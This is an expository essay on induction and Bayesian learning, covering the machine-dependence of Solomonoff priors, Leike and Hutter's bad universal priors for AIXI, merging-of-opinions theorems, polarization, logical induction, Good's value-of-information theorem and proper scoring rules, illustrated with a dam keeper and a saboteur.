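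The theorem also fixes the two machines before letting the record grow. Sterkenburg notes that if we fix the record first and then choose the machines, the ratio between the probabilities they give it can be anything. For any stretch of nights decided in advance, we can find a universal machine that favours whatever outcome we like.

Theorists usually respond by proving only what holds for every universal machine, and *Realism about the external world* (2026) proposes to treat only such results as predictions. One such result is that, if the river keeps rising, the probability of another rise approaches one. All Solomonoff learners agree on this, but it doesn't determine what to expect on any particular night.

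Attempts to find a natural universal machine have not worked. Markus Müller imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with shorter translating programs making a step more probable. This walk has no stable pattern, so we can't weight each machine by the share of time spent there. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that averaging over all the machines yields exactly the same class of priors as choosing a single machine. Choosing the weights for the average is therefore the same problem as choosing the machine.

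Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, combines this problem with Putnam's. Neth argues that defenders of the method can't claim both that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate and that computable approximations make up for the ideal being incomputable. Long-run agreement between the ideal priors depends on none of them ruling out anything that another allows. But every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones, so their disagreement may never go away. Accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences would be a substantive assumption about the world, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

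### What simplicity contributes

Many people take Solomonoff's theory to justify Occam's razor, since it favours short programs and provably predicts well. Sterkenburg doubts that it predicts well because it favours short programs. The bound on regret used only dominance, which any weights above zero provide. If a ten-bit program and a million-bit program swapped weights, the mixture would still dominate every predictor on the list, though it would learn the ten-bit program's pattern more slowly and the million-bit program's pattern more quickly.

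Sterkenburg also cites a theorem that we get the same class of universal priors if we replace the machine's fair coin flips with any other random source that is computable and gives no infinite sequence a positive probability. With a biased coin, two programs of equal length can have very different weights, so the link between weight and length is less direct. In any case, every prior favours simplicity in some language, because we can design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior makes most probable.

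Optimality doesn't single out one set of weights either. According to *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, by most of the usual measures, no predictor does at least as well as a universal mixture in every environment and better in some. This is true whichever weights the mixture uses. Raising one environment's weight improves predictions in that environment but probably worsens them in others.

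### Bad universal priors

A poor choice of universal Turing machine adds only a fixed number of bits to a predictor's loss, but it can do far more harm to an agent that has to act. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that takes the action with the highest expected reward under a universal prior.

In one construction, the agent cares only about its next $m$ steps. The machine that defines the prior reads $m$ random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's actions, so that "open" and "shut" have an even chance of being swapped at each step. The first $m$ rewards then don't depend on what the agent does. Every policy therefore looks equally good to the agent, even though the prior still gives positive weight to every computable environment.

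Their "dogmatic" prior is worse. Suppose the keeper has standing orders never to open the second sluice. The prior puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the keeper obeys, but gives zero reward forever once the keeper disobeys. As long as the keeper obeys, this world and the normal one predict the same readings, so no evidence shifts the weight between them. If the weights are 10/11 on this world and 1/11 on the normal one, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, disobeying has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09. The keeper will therefore never open the second sluice if obeying has an expected value above 0.1.

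Requiring short translating programs to and from some standard machine may not exclude such machines. In this example, the dogmatic machine can imitate the standard one with only four extra bits. In the other direction, the program's length depends mainly on the length of the policy's description, and "never open the second sluice" is short. The requirement also presupposes a standard machine, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge.

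Predicting and acting differ in the feedback they provide. The gauge shows whether the river rose regardless of the keeper's forecast, but it can't show what would have happened if the keeper had opened the sluice. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a point for each digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. If the agent cares only about the next point, the threat doesn't affect its choices and it learns normally. Forcing it to explore would also help, but it would have to try things that it expects to go very badly.

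So two agents can both give positive weight to every computable world, update correctly, and behave in completely different ways forever.

### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute measure of simplicity, and propose to measure accessibility instead. Accessibility depends on the length of the shortest set of directions to something. Three words are enough to direct someone who has a copy of *Hamlet* to the whole play, but someone who has never come across it needs directions about as long as a compressed copy of the text. A learner's "information vantage point" is everything it can draw on, including its data, its software and the languages it understands.

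This gives an answer to the puzzle about the function with $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. We can single out $f(x)=x$ after one observation. We have no short way to single out the rival cubic until we have seen all three observations, because we construct it from them. A mathematician who already had that cubic in a notebook would have a short way to single it out sooner.

Formally, they give the universal machine an extra tape, called an oracle, which holds the learner's background information $q$. The prior $M^q(x)$ is the probability that a random program with access to $q$ prints something that begins with $x$. Now take a rival whose program is $p$. Write $I_q(p:x)$ for the number of bits that the ideal learner with $q$ would save on the data $x$ if it were given $p$ as well, and $I_p(q:x)$ for the number that the ideal learner with $p$ would save if it were given $q$. Their theorem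 is that, for all data,

$$\text{regret of } M^q \text{ against } p \;\le\; I_q(p:x) - I_p(q:x) + c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the reference machine.

Suppose that over a thousand nights an ideal learner would lose 500 bits with the keeper's information, 650 with the rival's, and 450 with both. The rival's program would save the keeper's ideal learner 50 bits, and the keeper's information would save the rival's 200. The bound is then 50 minus 200, so the keeper's ideal learner loses at least 150 fewer bits than the rival's, give or take $c$.

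This improves on the older bound, which grew with the whole length of the rival's program. An almanac with a million random digits unrelated to the river has a very long program, but it can't get far ahead because it contains no information about the data. If the river behaves like a coin toss each night, an almanac that happens to contain the next thousand nights can get a thousand bits ahead, and no method could have prevented that.

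A second theorem shows that nobody can reliably produce such an almanac from nothing. If a short program writes the rival, even using random numbers, the rival's expected extra information about the data is at most the program's length plus a constant. Lucky guesses are possible, but their probability halves with each additional bit.

### How much this settles

Ebtekar and colleagues note that when $q$ is finite, their method is ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different universal machine. Its results therefore still depend on the choice of machine, but they give a reason to choose one over another, which is that the chosen machine represents what you actually have. A learner who knows several programming languages can store translators for all of them in $q$ and then needs only a short pointer to each.

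It may seem odd to give a hypothesis more weight because it is easy to look up. Reading the saboteur's notebook would make "*a* forever" more accessible to the keeper without providing any evidence about the river. The defence is that the theorem guarantees that no method you could have used instead would have done much better, not that accessible hypotheses are likely to be true. This is a good answer for someone who wants low regret, but it doesn't answer Hume, because the theorem allows that every accessible method may fail.

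The result is also limited to log loss, where a learner can hedge. As with meta-induction, the guarantee fails if the learner must say "rise" or "no rise" outright. Putnam's construction then gives a river on which $M^q$ is wrong every night, and a constant forecast beats it without any special information about the river. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that this river is unnatural, because constructing it means waiting for the slowest programs to finish, which takes longer than any computable function of their length. That is reassuring about $M^q$, but it doesn't help a real learner, whose own Putnam sequence takes little computation.

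Real learners can partly approximate such a prior. One method runs all programs in parallel and gives each $n$-bit program prefix a $2^{-n}$ share of the computing time. It competes with every learner whose program is both short and fast, but the time it needs doubles with each extra bit in that program. Competing with a ten-bit program takes about a thousand times that program's running time, and competing with a hundred-bit program is infeasible.

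Two learners with identical information can still make different forecasts if their scoring starts at different times. Suppose the river has risen on each of the last million nights. A learner that has been scored on all those nights must by now be nearly certain of another rise, because otherwise its total loss would keep growing relative to that of a program that always predicts a rise. If a learner instead treats those nights as background and is scored only from tonight, it has to do well against every program that is short when written for tonight onwards. One of these programs predicts no rise tonight, and it is short because it doesn't need to specify that a million nights have passed. So this learner always gives "no rise" at least some fixed probability, however long the run has been. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend scoring continuously to keep total loss low, and starting afresh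 to get a guarantee on each separate episode.

Sterkenburg's most damaging point against Solomonoff induction as a gold standard is that any computable method counts as an approximation to it, for some machine and some limit on running time. The claim that powerful learners approach the ideal is therefore empty until we specify which ideal. Fixing the vantage point gives the claim some content. If the keeper and the saboteur pooled all their information, agreed on a reference machine and scored their predictions by log loss over the same nights, they would have the same benchmark, and each could get close to it with enough computation. If they keep separate archives, they have good reason to start from different priors, and faster computers won't give either of them the information in the other's archive.

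## When do learners with different priors come to make the same predictions?

Learners who start from different priors may still end up with nearly the same forecasts if they watch the same events for long enough. Suppose the keeper and the saboteur toss a bent coin to pass the time. Both assume that it has a fixed chance of landing heads, its bias, but they don't know what the bias is. The keeper starts with the prior Beta(1,1), which treats every bias as equally probable. The saboteur starts with Beta(10,1), which strongly favours high ones. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, a learner who started with Beta($a$,$b$) gives heads on the next toss a probability of

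$$\frac{a+h}{a+b+n}.$$

The prior acts like $a$ imaginary heads and $b$ imaginary tails, which real tosses soon outnumber. Laplace's rule, the keeper's case, is an example.

The engineer is convinced that no coin can favour heads. Their prior treats all biases up to one half as equally probable and gives higher biases zero probability.

| Tosses | Heads | Keeper | Saboteur | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
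| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.696 | 0.721 | 0.489 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.7000 | 0.7002 | 0.4999 |

The engineer's predictions never come to match the other two's, because conditioning can't raise the probability of a bias that started at zero. The keeper and the saboteur come to make the same predictions, but they still have different priors, and a different run of tosses would have moved them differently. Mathematicians call this convergence "merging of opinions", and their theorems about it concern predictions, not methods or priors.

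### What Blackwell and Dubins proved

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins found a general condition for merging. Their theorem treats each learner as a probability measure, which gives a probability to every event in an endless sequence of tosses. These include events that a few tosses can settle, such as heads on toss 5, and events that take infinitely many, such as heads making up 70% of tosses in the long run.

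Let $P$ and $Q$ be two such measures. $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$ if $P$ gives probability zero to every event to which $Q$ gives zero. So if $P$ gives an event any positive probability, $Q$ does too. The total variation distance between the measures is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

$$d(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

The total variation distance between two probability measures $P$ and $Q$ is 0 if they are identical, and 1 if one assigns probability 1 to an event to which the other assigns probability 0. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is that if $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, then, with $P$-probability one, the distance between their forecasts for the whole future shrinks to zero as both are updated on the same data.

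The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* tracks the ratio of the probabilities that two learners gave to the record so far. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the saboteur's probability for that exact record is 0.44 times the keeper's. If heads keep coming up 70% of the time, the ratio settles at $10 \times 0.7^9$, or about 0.40. While two learners' forecasts differ, some possible outcomes would change the ratio, so once it has settled for good, their forecasts must have come together. The engineer's probability for the same record is about 1/18,000 of the keeper's, and this ratio keeps falling towards zero.

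Because the guarantee holds according to $P$, one learner can be certain of agreement while the other is not. The engineer's measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the keeper's, since the engineer allows nothing that the keeper rules out. The engineer is therefore certain that they will come to agree. The keeper thinks there is an even chance that the bias is above one half, in which case they won't. *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity* (2018) reports a complaint by Clark Glymour, John Earman and others that such theorems describe how Bayesians believe they will behave rather than how they actually will.

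Even the keeper gives probability zero to the long-run frequency being exactly 0.65, so the theorem doesn't cover a coin with exactly that bias. QuantEcon uses a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, to show that the predictions of learners like the keeper and the saboteur merge for that coin too.

Two learners can agree about which finite records are possible and still never come to make the same predictions. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* gives the example of one learner who is certain that a coin is fair and another who is certain that its bias is one third. Both think any finite record could occur, but no record will change either forecast. As Zaffora Blando explains, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that absolute continuity is also necessary. $P$ can be certain of merging with $Q$ in Blackwell and Dubins's sense only if $P$ is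 absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$.

### The next toss and the whole future

Two learners with different priors can nearly agree about the next toss of a coin long before they agree about the whole sequence of future tosses. In a simulation by QuantEcon, one learner with the prior Beta(1,8) and another with Beta(8,1) watched 600 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.65. By the end, their forecasts for the next toss differed by only 0.011, but the total variation distance between their forecasts for the whole future had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. That distance was still large because forecasts for the whole future depend on beliefs about the long-run frequency of heads, and those beliefs still differed noticeably. An approximation on the same page implies that it would take about 340,000 tosses to reduce the total variation distance to 0.01. The forecasts for the next toss come within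 0.01 of each other after about 700 tosses.

Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and strong merging of opinions*, extended Blackwell and Dubins's work to weaker senses of merging. Weak merging requires only that forecasts for the next observation come together. Learners can merge weakly without ever merging strongly. Suppose the keeper thinks the river has an even chance of rising every night, whatever happened before, while the saboteur thinks the chance on night $n$ is

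$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4\sqrt{n}}.$$

On night 10,000, they differ by only 0.0025. But the squares of these differences, $1/(16n)$, have an infinite sum, so neither measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. One could eventually tell the two hypotheses apart using a suitably weighted count of rises, so the saboteur is certain of an event in the infinite future that the keeper rules out. The total variation distance between the two measures is 1 from the first night on.

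Weak merging is enough for many purposes, including some in which the learners are opponents. Kalai and Lehrer used merging to study games that the same players repeat endlessly. They showed that rational players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone, if this equilibrium play is absolutely continuous with respect to the players' beliefs (as explained in Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando 2026, *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*). Under that condition, the keeper and the saboteur could come to predict each other's moves well while still doing their best to defeat each other.

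### Betting against two forecasters

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem starts from what one of the learners believes, while Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, starts from how their forecasts turn out. He proves a version of Jeffreys's law, the statistician Philip Dawid's name for the principle that successful forecasters come to agree.

Vovk describes a game in which a player called Sceptic bets against two forecasters. Sceptic starts with one unit of play money against each forecaster and may never go into debt. Every night, both forecasters announce probabilities for the whole future and must sell tickets at those prices. For example, a forecaster who gives the river a 0.8 probability of rising tonight must charge 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rises. A forecaster is discredited if Sceptic's capital from betting against them grows without bound.

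To follow the strategy for a single night, suppose the keeper gives a rise a probability of 0.8 and the saboteur gives it 0.2. Sceptic blends the two forecasts by multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to one. Here the blend gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. Sceptic then bets against each forecaster as if the blend were right, spreading all the capital so that each outcome multiplies it by the blend's probability for that outcome divided by the forecaster's.

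| What the river does | Capital against the keeper | Capital against the saboteur | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | × 0.625 | × 2.5 | × 1.5625 |
| Does not rise | × 2.5 | × 0.625 | × 1.5625 |

Sceptic loses money to whichever forecaster came closer, but wins more from the other, and the product of the two capitals grows by the same factor whatever the river does. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the forecasters' probabilities for outcome $x$, this factor is

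$$\frac{1}{H^2}, \qquad \text{where } H = \sum_x \sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}.$$

$H$ is 1 when the forecasts are the same and smaller when they differ. After 20 nights of the same disagreement, the product is about 7,500, so Sceptic has multiplied the initial stake by a factor of at least 86 against one of the forecasters.

For forecasts of one night at a time, Vovk gives an explicit bound. When there are only two possible outcomes, it implies that Sceptic can ensure

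$$\ln K_1 + \ln K_2 \ge \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - q_i)^2,$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are Sceptic's capitals after $n$ nights, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two forecasts for a rise on night $i$. If Sceptic never turns one unit into more than 100 against either forecaster, then the sum on the right is never more than about 9.2. The forecasters can therefore differ by 0.1 or more on at most 921 nights, and by one half or more on at most 36. An earlier paper by the same mathematician, *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2008), developed results of this kind, which apply to each individual sequence and hold after any finite number of nights.

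This result comes closest to a proof that successful predictors must agree. It assumes nothing about how the river behaves, how the forecasters reason or what they want. It also applies when success is measured by log loss. Sceptic's capital against the keeper is the blend's probability for the record divided by the keeper's, so its logarithm is the keeper's regret against the blend. Any two learners whose regret against the blend stays bounded must therefore come to agree about the next night.

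A learner could reject that requirement by adopting the looser standard, which allows mistakes that never stop but become ever rarer, because such mistakes can still let Sceptic win without limit. Forecasters can also agree without predicting well. If both always give a probability of one half that a river will rise overnight, and it rises every night, the blend also gives one half and this strategy never wins anything.

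For forecasts of the whole future, Sceptic waits until the two forecasts differ by more than some margin. Vovk shows that the difference must appear in their probabilities for some finite stretch of nights, so Sceptic buys tickets on what will happen over that stretch and holds them until it ends. Each round multiplies the product of the capitals by more than a fixed factor. If the forecasters keep differing by more than the margin, there are infinitely many rounds, and the product grows without bound. Sceptic divides the initial capital among ever smaller margins to cover every lasting disagreement. So either the total variation distance between the forecasts shrinks to zero or at least one forecaster is discredited. This result doesn't require absolute continuity.

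But the stretch of nights Sceptic needs can be any length, and Vovk knows of no result for long-range forecasts that limits how long agreement takes. If the saboteur expects a chance of $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4\sqrt{n}}$, for example, Sceptic's strategy must eventually discredit either the saboteur or the keeper, but the product of the two capitals takes more than $10^{63}$ nights to reach 10,000. Until then, both forecasters could have excellent records and still disagree as much as possible about the infinite future.

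### Which sequences bring learners together?

"With probability one" doesn't specify which sequences produce merging. Huttegger and colleagues use the theory of algorithmic randomness to identify them for weak merging. Relative to a computable prior, a sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every statistical test in a large class that programs can specify. For a learner certain that a coin is fair, such a sequence has no pattern that would help predict the next toss, but it obeys statistical laws, such as heads making up half of all tosses in the long run.

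Suppose the keeper and a saboteur each have a computable prior that gives every finite record a positive probability. The saboteur's prior is close enough to the keeper's if the keeper expects the saboteur's total log loss to exceed the keeper's own by no more than some fixed amount, however long they go on. Huttegger and colleagues prove that a sequence is random relative to the keeper's prior exactly when, on that sequence, the keeper merges with every saboteur whose prior is close enough, and does so quickly enough that the total divergence between their next-toss forecasts is finite.

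For example, suppose the keeper is certain that the coin is fair, while the saboteur assigns 99% probability to that and 1% to the coin alternating between heads and tails forever. The keeper expects the odd hypothesis to add less than 0.015 bits to the saboteur's total log loss, so the saboteur's prior is close enough. On a typical sequence, the saboteur soon drops the odd hypothesis and the two agree. But if the coin does alternate, then after 20 tosses the saboteur is more than 99.9% sure of the next toss, while the keeper still gives heads a probability of one half. An alternating sequence is not random relative to the keeper's prior, so it's no surprise that their predictions don't merge.

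Zaffora Blando proves a related result about strong merging. If two learners with computable priors agree about which sequences are random, under any of several standard definitions of randomness, each is certain of merging with the other. Random sequences must obey certain statistical laws, so she interprets such learners as having compatible beliefs about the uniformity of nature. Their priors can differ, but they must expect the same long-run regularities, which is a weaker form of Hume's Uniformity Principle. Shared data can't create this agreement if one learner ruled out those regularities at the start.

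### Consensus or polarization

A small amount of shared evidence can move reasonable people's beliefs further apart. Nielsen and Stewart give an example in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that also applies to the dam. The keeper thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain valve is sound, and the saboteur thinks there is a 90% chance. They are about to toss a fair coin. Both give a 50% probability to the claim that either the valve is sound and the coin will land heads, or the valve is faulty and the coin will land tails. The coin lands heads, so the claim is now true only if the valve is sound. Conditioning correctly on this shared observation moves the keeper's probability for the claim to 10% and the saboteur's to 90%.

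Nielsen and Stewart compare such cases with a 1979 psychology experiment, in which people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime read the same conflicting studies and ended up further apart. Some psychologists took this as a clear sign of irrationality. The mathematics shows that moving further apart isn't enough to prove people irrational, though the participants may still have reasoned badly.

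One might expect an endless supply of evidence to prevent this. Nielsen and Stewart show that it need not, using a result that they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. Any measure $P$ can be divided into two parts,

$$P = \delta P^a + (1-\delta)P^s,$$

where $P^a$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, and $P^s$ is certain of some event that $Q$ rules out. Suppose $Q$ allows every finite record that $P$ allows, and the data eventually settle every question on which the learners have opinions. Then $P$ gives probability $\delta$ to the total variation distance shrinking to zero, and probability $1-\delta$ to its growing to 1. The learner with measure $P$ gives no probability at all to anything in between, such as the distance settling at 0.6.

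For the keeper and the engineer, $\delta$ is one half. The keeper thinks the bias is as likely to be above one half as not. They will agree unless it is above one half, in which case their forecasts will end up as far apart as possible. On the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, Sceptic would discredit the engineer.

Learners can polarize in this sense and still make nearly the same predictions. Suppose the clerk has the keeper's prior except for a 1% suspicion that the bias is exactly 0.65. The clerk then gives polarization a 1% chance. If the suspicion is right, the clerk will become nearly certain that heads will make up exactly 65% of tosses in the long run, while the keeper will always give that event probability zero. But both will come to give heads on the next toss a probability close to 0.65, so their disagreement would make no noticeable difference to anyone acting on that toss.

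Nielsen and Stewart argue that rational learners can't always avoid ruling things out. In spaces as large as the set of infinite sequences, every prior must give probability zero to some possibilities, and no single measure has all the others absolutely continuous with respect to it. Earman has considered the idea that agreement about what to rule out partly defines a scientific community. That may describe some communities well, but Nielsen and Stewart point out that it builds the agreement into the definition.

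### Are Bayesians too sure of success?

If $P$ gives the true chances and $Q$ is a learner's prior, merging means that the learner's forecasts become accurate. Related theorems show that a Bayesian is certain of converging to the truth about any question that the infinite record would settle. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) regards this certainty as a defect.

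A Bayesian whose prior covers every range of biases will almost always learn the bias of a coin. It is harder to decide whether the digits in an endless string of 0s and 1s eventually repeat in a fixed cycle. If a learner still gives both answers some probability after any finite record, an opponent could keep the learner wavering forever by repeating a pattern until the learner trusts it and then breaking it. Belot proves that such open-minded learners fail on typical sequences, in the topological sense that the sequences on which they succeed form a meagre set. Yet these learners give failure a probability of zero, just as they do with the coin. Belot concludes that the Bayesian account of rationality requires a kind of arrogance.

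In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022), Simon Huttegger replies that most of the worry disappears if we think of convergence as learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. After any finite number of digits, a Bayesian can admit some chance of being badly wrong, and the certainty appears only in the limit. This seems a fair answer for forecasts, which concern the next night or the next thousand, but it is less satisfying for questions such as whether the digits will ever repeat, because finite records may never come close to an answer. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), Huttegger accepts that standard probability theory can't adequately represent the possibility that some hypotheses are forever out of reach, and he proposes a nonstandard version.

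How much the complaint matters also depends on the problem. *Pride and Probability* shows that convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several natural classes of problems, but that every sufficiently complex class includes problems for which it is not typical.

Another way to allow Bayesians more humility is to drop countable additivity, the rule that when an endless list of events exclude each other, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. But *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that without this rule, two opinions can give the same probability to every finite record and still differ about the infinite future. Suppose the saboteur holds one of these opinions and the keeper holds an equal mixture of both. The saboteur's opinion is absolutely continuous with respect to the keeper's, but no finite record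 favours either half of the mixture, so the keeper's opinion never moves towards the saboteur's.

Pomatto and colleagues connect this with the problem of exposing fake experts. If experts may announce any opinion of this permissive kind, then for any test that a well-informed expert would probably pass, an ignorant one has a way of choosing an opinion at random that will probably pass whatever happens. If experts may announce only opinions that merge with every compatible opinion, some tests can catch the ignorant ones. A community that gives up merging may therefore also lose the ability to tell informed experts from ignorant ones.

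### Data that learners don't share

All of these guarantees assume that the learners see the same things. Suppose the river rises only on odd nights. If the keeper reads the gauge only on odd nights and the saboteur only on even nights, each will predict their own readings perfectly, but the keeper will expect the river to rise every night and the saboteur will expect it never to rise. Agents with different goals may well choose to look at different things.

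Forecasters who watch the same gauge may still make different predictions if it is hard to read. Vovk considers forecasters who never treat any observation as certain. If the gauge is always in fog and neither forecaster ever changes their opinion about what it showed, the prices of Sceptic's tickets never change, so Sceptic wins nothing from either forecaster, however much they disagree. Vovk recovers the law by requiring that the forecasters' probabilities for each finite stretch of nights converge. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, likewise proves that opinions still merge when evidence is uncertain but "solid", though not in general when it is "fluid", meaning roughly that later evidence may change its weight.

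Some questions, like the one about ravens that nobody sees, can't be answered by any amount of shared data. In another of Belot's examples, a learner watches an endless series of coin tosses and must decide whether the coin has a two-thirds bias towards heads or towards tails, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. If the kind of coin doesn't affect how it lands, the learner can work out only the bias from the tosses. If the keeper starts out 90% sure that the coin is a nickel and the saboteur 90% sure that it is a dime, both will stay that sure, while their predictions about the next toss grow ever closer.

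### Questions that proof never settles

Mathematical reasoners can face the same problem without any hidden coins. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a way of giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each statement has a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and the ticket's price is the reasoner's probability. A program keeps adding to a list of proven theorems as traders buy and sell the tickets. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy a computer can run efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This is much like Vovk's idea, with many traders in place of Sceptic.

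If the axioms prove a statement, its price approaches one dollar, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it for less and collecting the dollar. If they refute it, its price approaches zero. So logical inductors with the same axioms eventually agree about every statement those axioms prove or refute, however different their initial prices were.

But some statements are undecidable, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them. One example, under the standard axioms of set theory, is the continuum hypothesis, which is that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. A logical inductor's price for an undecidable statement settles strictly between zero and one dollar, but the ban on unlimited profits doesn't determine where.

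Multiplying one logical inductor's odds on the continuum hypothesis by nine, and adjusting the prices of related statements to match, produces a second logical inductor. If a trader could make unlimited profits from the second, a trader could also make them from the first by placing corresponding bets, because the gains and losses would differ by a factor of at most nine. That is impossible, so the second inductor can't be exploited this way either. If the first inductor's price for the hypothesis settles at 50 cents, the second's settles at 90. The two will agree about every theorem anyone proves from those axioms, but the 40-cent gap will remain.

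## Do different goals call for different ways of forming beliefs?

The keeper wants a dry valley and the saboteur wants a flooded one, but so far their goals haven't affected their forecasts, because both wanted to know the same thing about the same river. Their forecasts could still differ if they had different priors, hypotheses or data. Most agents also have to decide what to find out, in how much detail, and how sure to be before they act. Goals plainly affect those decisions, but it is less clear whether they should also affect how an agent weighs the evidence it already has.

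### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before it acts. Graves (1989) notes in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that Leonard Savage also proved this.

Suppose an agent must choose an act $a$, whose utility $u(a,s)$ depends on the state of the world $s$. If it chooses without looking, the most it can expect is

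$$V_0 = \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

Let $a^*$ be the act that achieves this. Now suppose the agent can first observe a result $e$ for free, condition on it, and then choose. Its expected utility is

$$V_1 = \sum_e P(e)\, \max_a \sum_s P(s \mid e)\,u(a,s).$$

An agent that looked at the evidence and then did $a^*$ regardless would expect $V_0$, because averaging $P(s \mid e)$ over the possible results gives back $P(s)$. But after each result the agent can pick the act that is best given that result, which is at least as good as $a^*$. So $V_1$ is never less than $V_0$, and it is greater if some result with positive probability would make another act better than $a^*$.

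Suppose the river has an even chance of rising tonight. The keeper can take or decline a bet that wins 10 if the river rises and loses 10 if it does not. The saboteur can take or decline the reverse bet. The clerk's bet pays nothing either way. Without more information, all three bets are worth 0. A free test then becomes available that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the river will rise.

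| Agent | If the test indicates a rise | If it indicates no rise | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | Takes the bet, expects 6 | Declines, gets 0 | 3 |
| Saboteur | Declines, gets 0 | Takes the bet, expects 6 | 3 |
| Clerk | Gets 0 | Gets 0 | 0 |

The keeper and the saboteur want opposite things from the river, but the test is worth the same to both. If the test indicates a rise, all three agents should assign a probability of 0.8 to a rise, including the clerk, who had no reason to look. Their goals affect only what they would pay for the test. At a price of 1, the keeper and the saboteur would buy it and the clerk would not.

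The theorem applies only if looking is free, meaning that it has no downside for the agent, such as lost time or the unpleasantness of bad news. Looking must also not change anything that determines whether the acts succeed, so the theorem doesn't apply if the saboteur attacks as soon as the keeper turns to read the gauge. Finally, the agent must be certain that it will condition on what it sees. Suppose the chance of a rise is 60%, so that the keeper's bet is worth 2, and the "test" is a coin toss unrelated to the river. A keeper who knows that tails would still frighten them out of the bet expects only 1 if they look.

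Graves extends the theorem to uncertain evidence, such as a gauge seen in fog. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't extend to every agent with imprecise beliefs or desires. Take again the claim that either a valve is sound and a fair coin will land heads, or the valve is faulty and the coin will land tails. Suppose the keeper can say only that the chance of a sound valve is between 10% and 90%. Before the toss, the claim still has a probability of one half, so a bet on it that wins 12 or loses 10 is worth 1. Once the keeper sees the coin land, whichever way it falls, the claim's probability could be anything from 10% to 90%. At 10%, the bet has an expected loss of 7.8. A keeper who judges bets by the worst case would therefore decline it after seeing the coin, and would pay beforehand to avoid seeing it.

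Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, calls it Bayesian lore that every apparent exception to the theorem involves a hidden cost of learning. Such a cost explains the case of unpleasant news but not that of the imprecise keeper, whose trouble comes from the worst-case rule. A saboteur who used the same rule for the reverse bet would have the same trouble, so this exception doesn't depend on which outcome an agent wants.

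### Scoring forecasts

Someone with a stake in the river may still have a reason to announce a probability they don't believe. For example, the keeper might exaggerate the danger to get more sandbags. A scoring rule penalizes a forecaster based on the forecast and what happened. It is *proper* if forecasters who care only about the penalty expect to do best by announcing the probability they believe.

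The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a well-known example in 1950. The penalty is the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where a rise counts as 1 and no rise as 0. If you believe that the chance of a rise is $q$ and announce $p$, your expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

You can't change the last term, and the term before it is smallest when $p=q$. Log loss is also proper, but the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not, because someone who is 60% sure of a rise expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and only 0.40 for reporting 100%.

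So two agents can measure accuracy in different ways and still have a reason to hold the same probability. But they may disagree about which mistakes are worse. Suppose the river rises on 90% of nights and the keeper has to rely on one of two almanacs, a bold one that always gives 0.999 and a timid one that always gives 0.75. Compared with a forecast of 0.9, the bold almanac adds about 0.010 to the expected squared penalty and the timid one adds 0.023. Under log loss, the bold almanac adds 0.53 bits a night and the timid one only 0.10. Someone who uses log loss because they fear confident errors will choose the timid almanac, and someone who uses the squared penalty will choose the bold one. This disagreement matters for real learners because they usually have to settle for an approximation.

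### What competence requires

Good's theorem concerns an agent that already has probabilities and uses them correctly. Some recent theorems instead assume that an agent succeeds and derive what it must know. The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 is an older claim of this sort, but it shows much less than people often think. A regulator that always does the same thing can satisfy it, so the theorem doesn't show that anything able to control a system must contain a model of that system.

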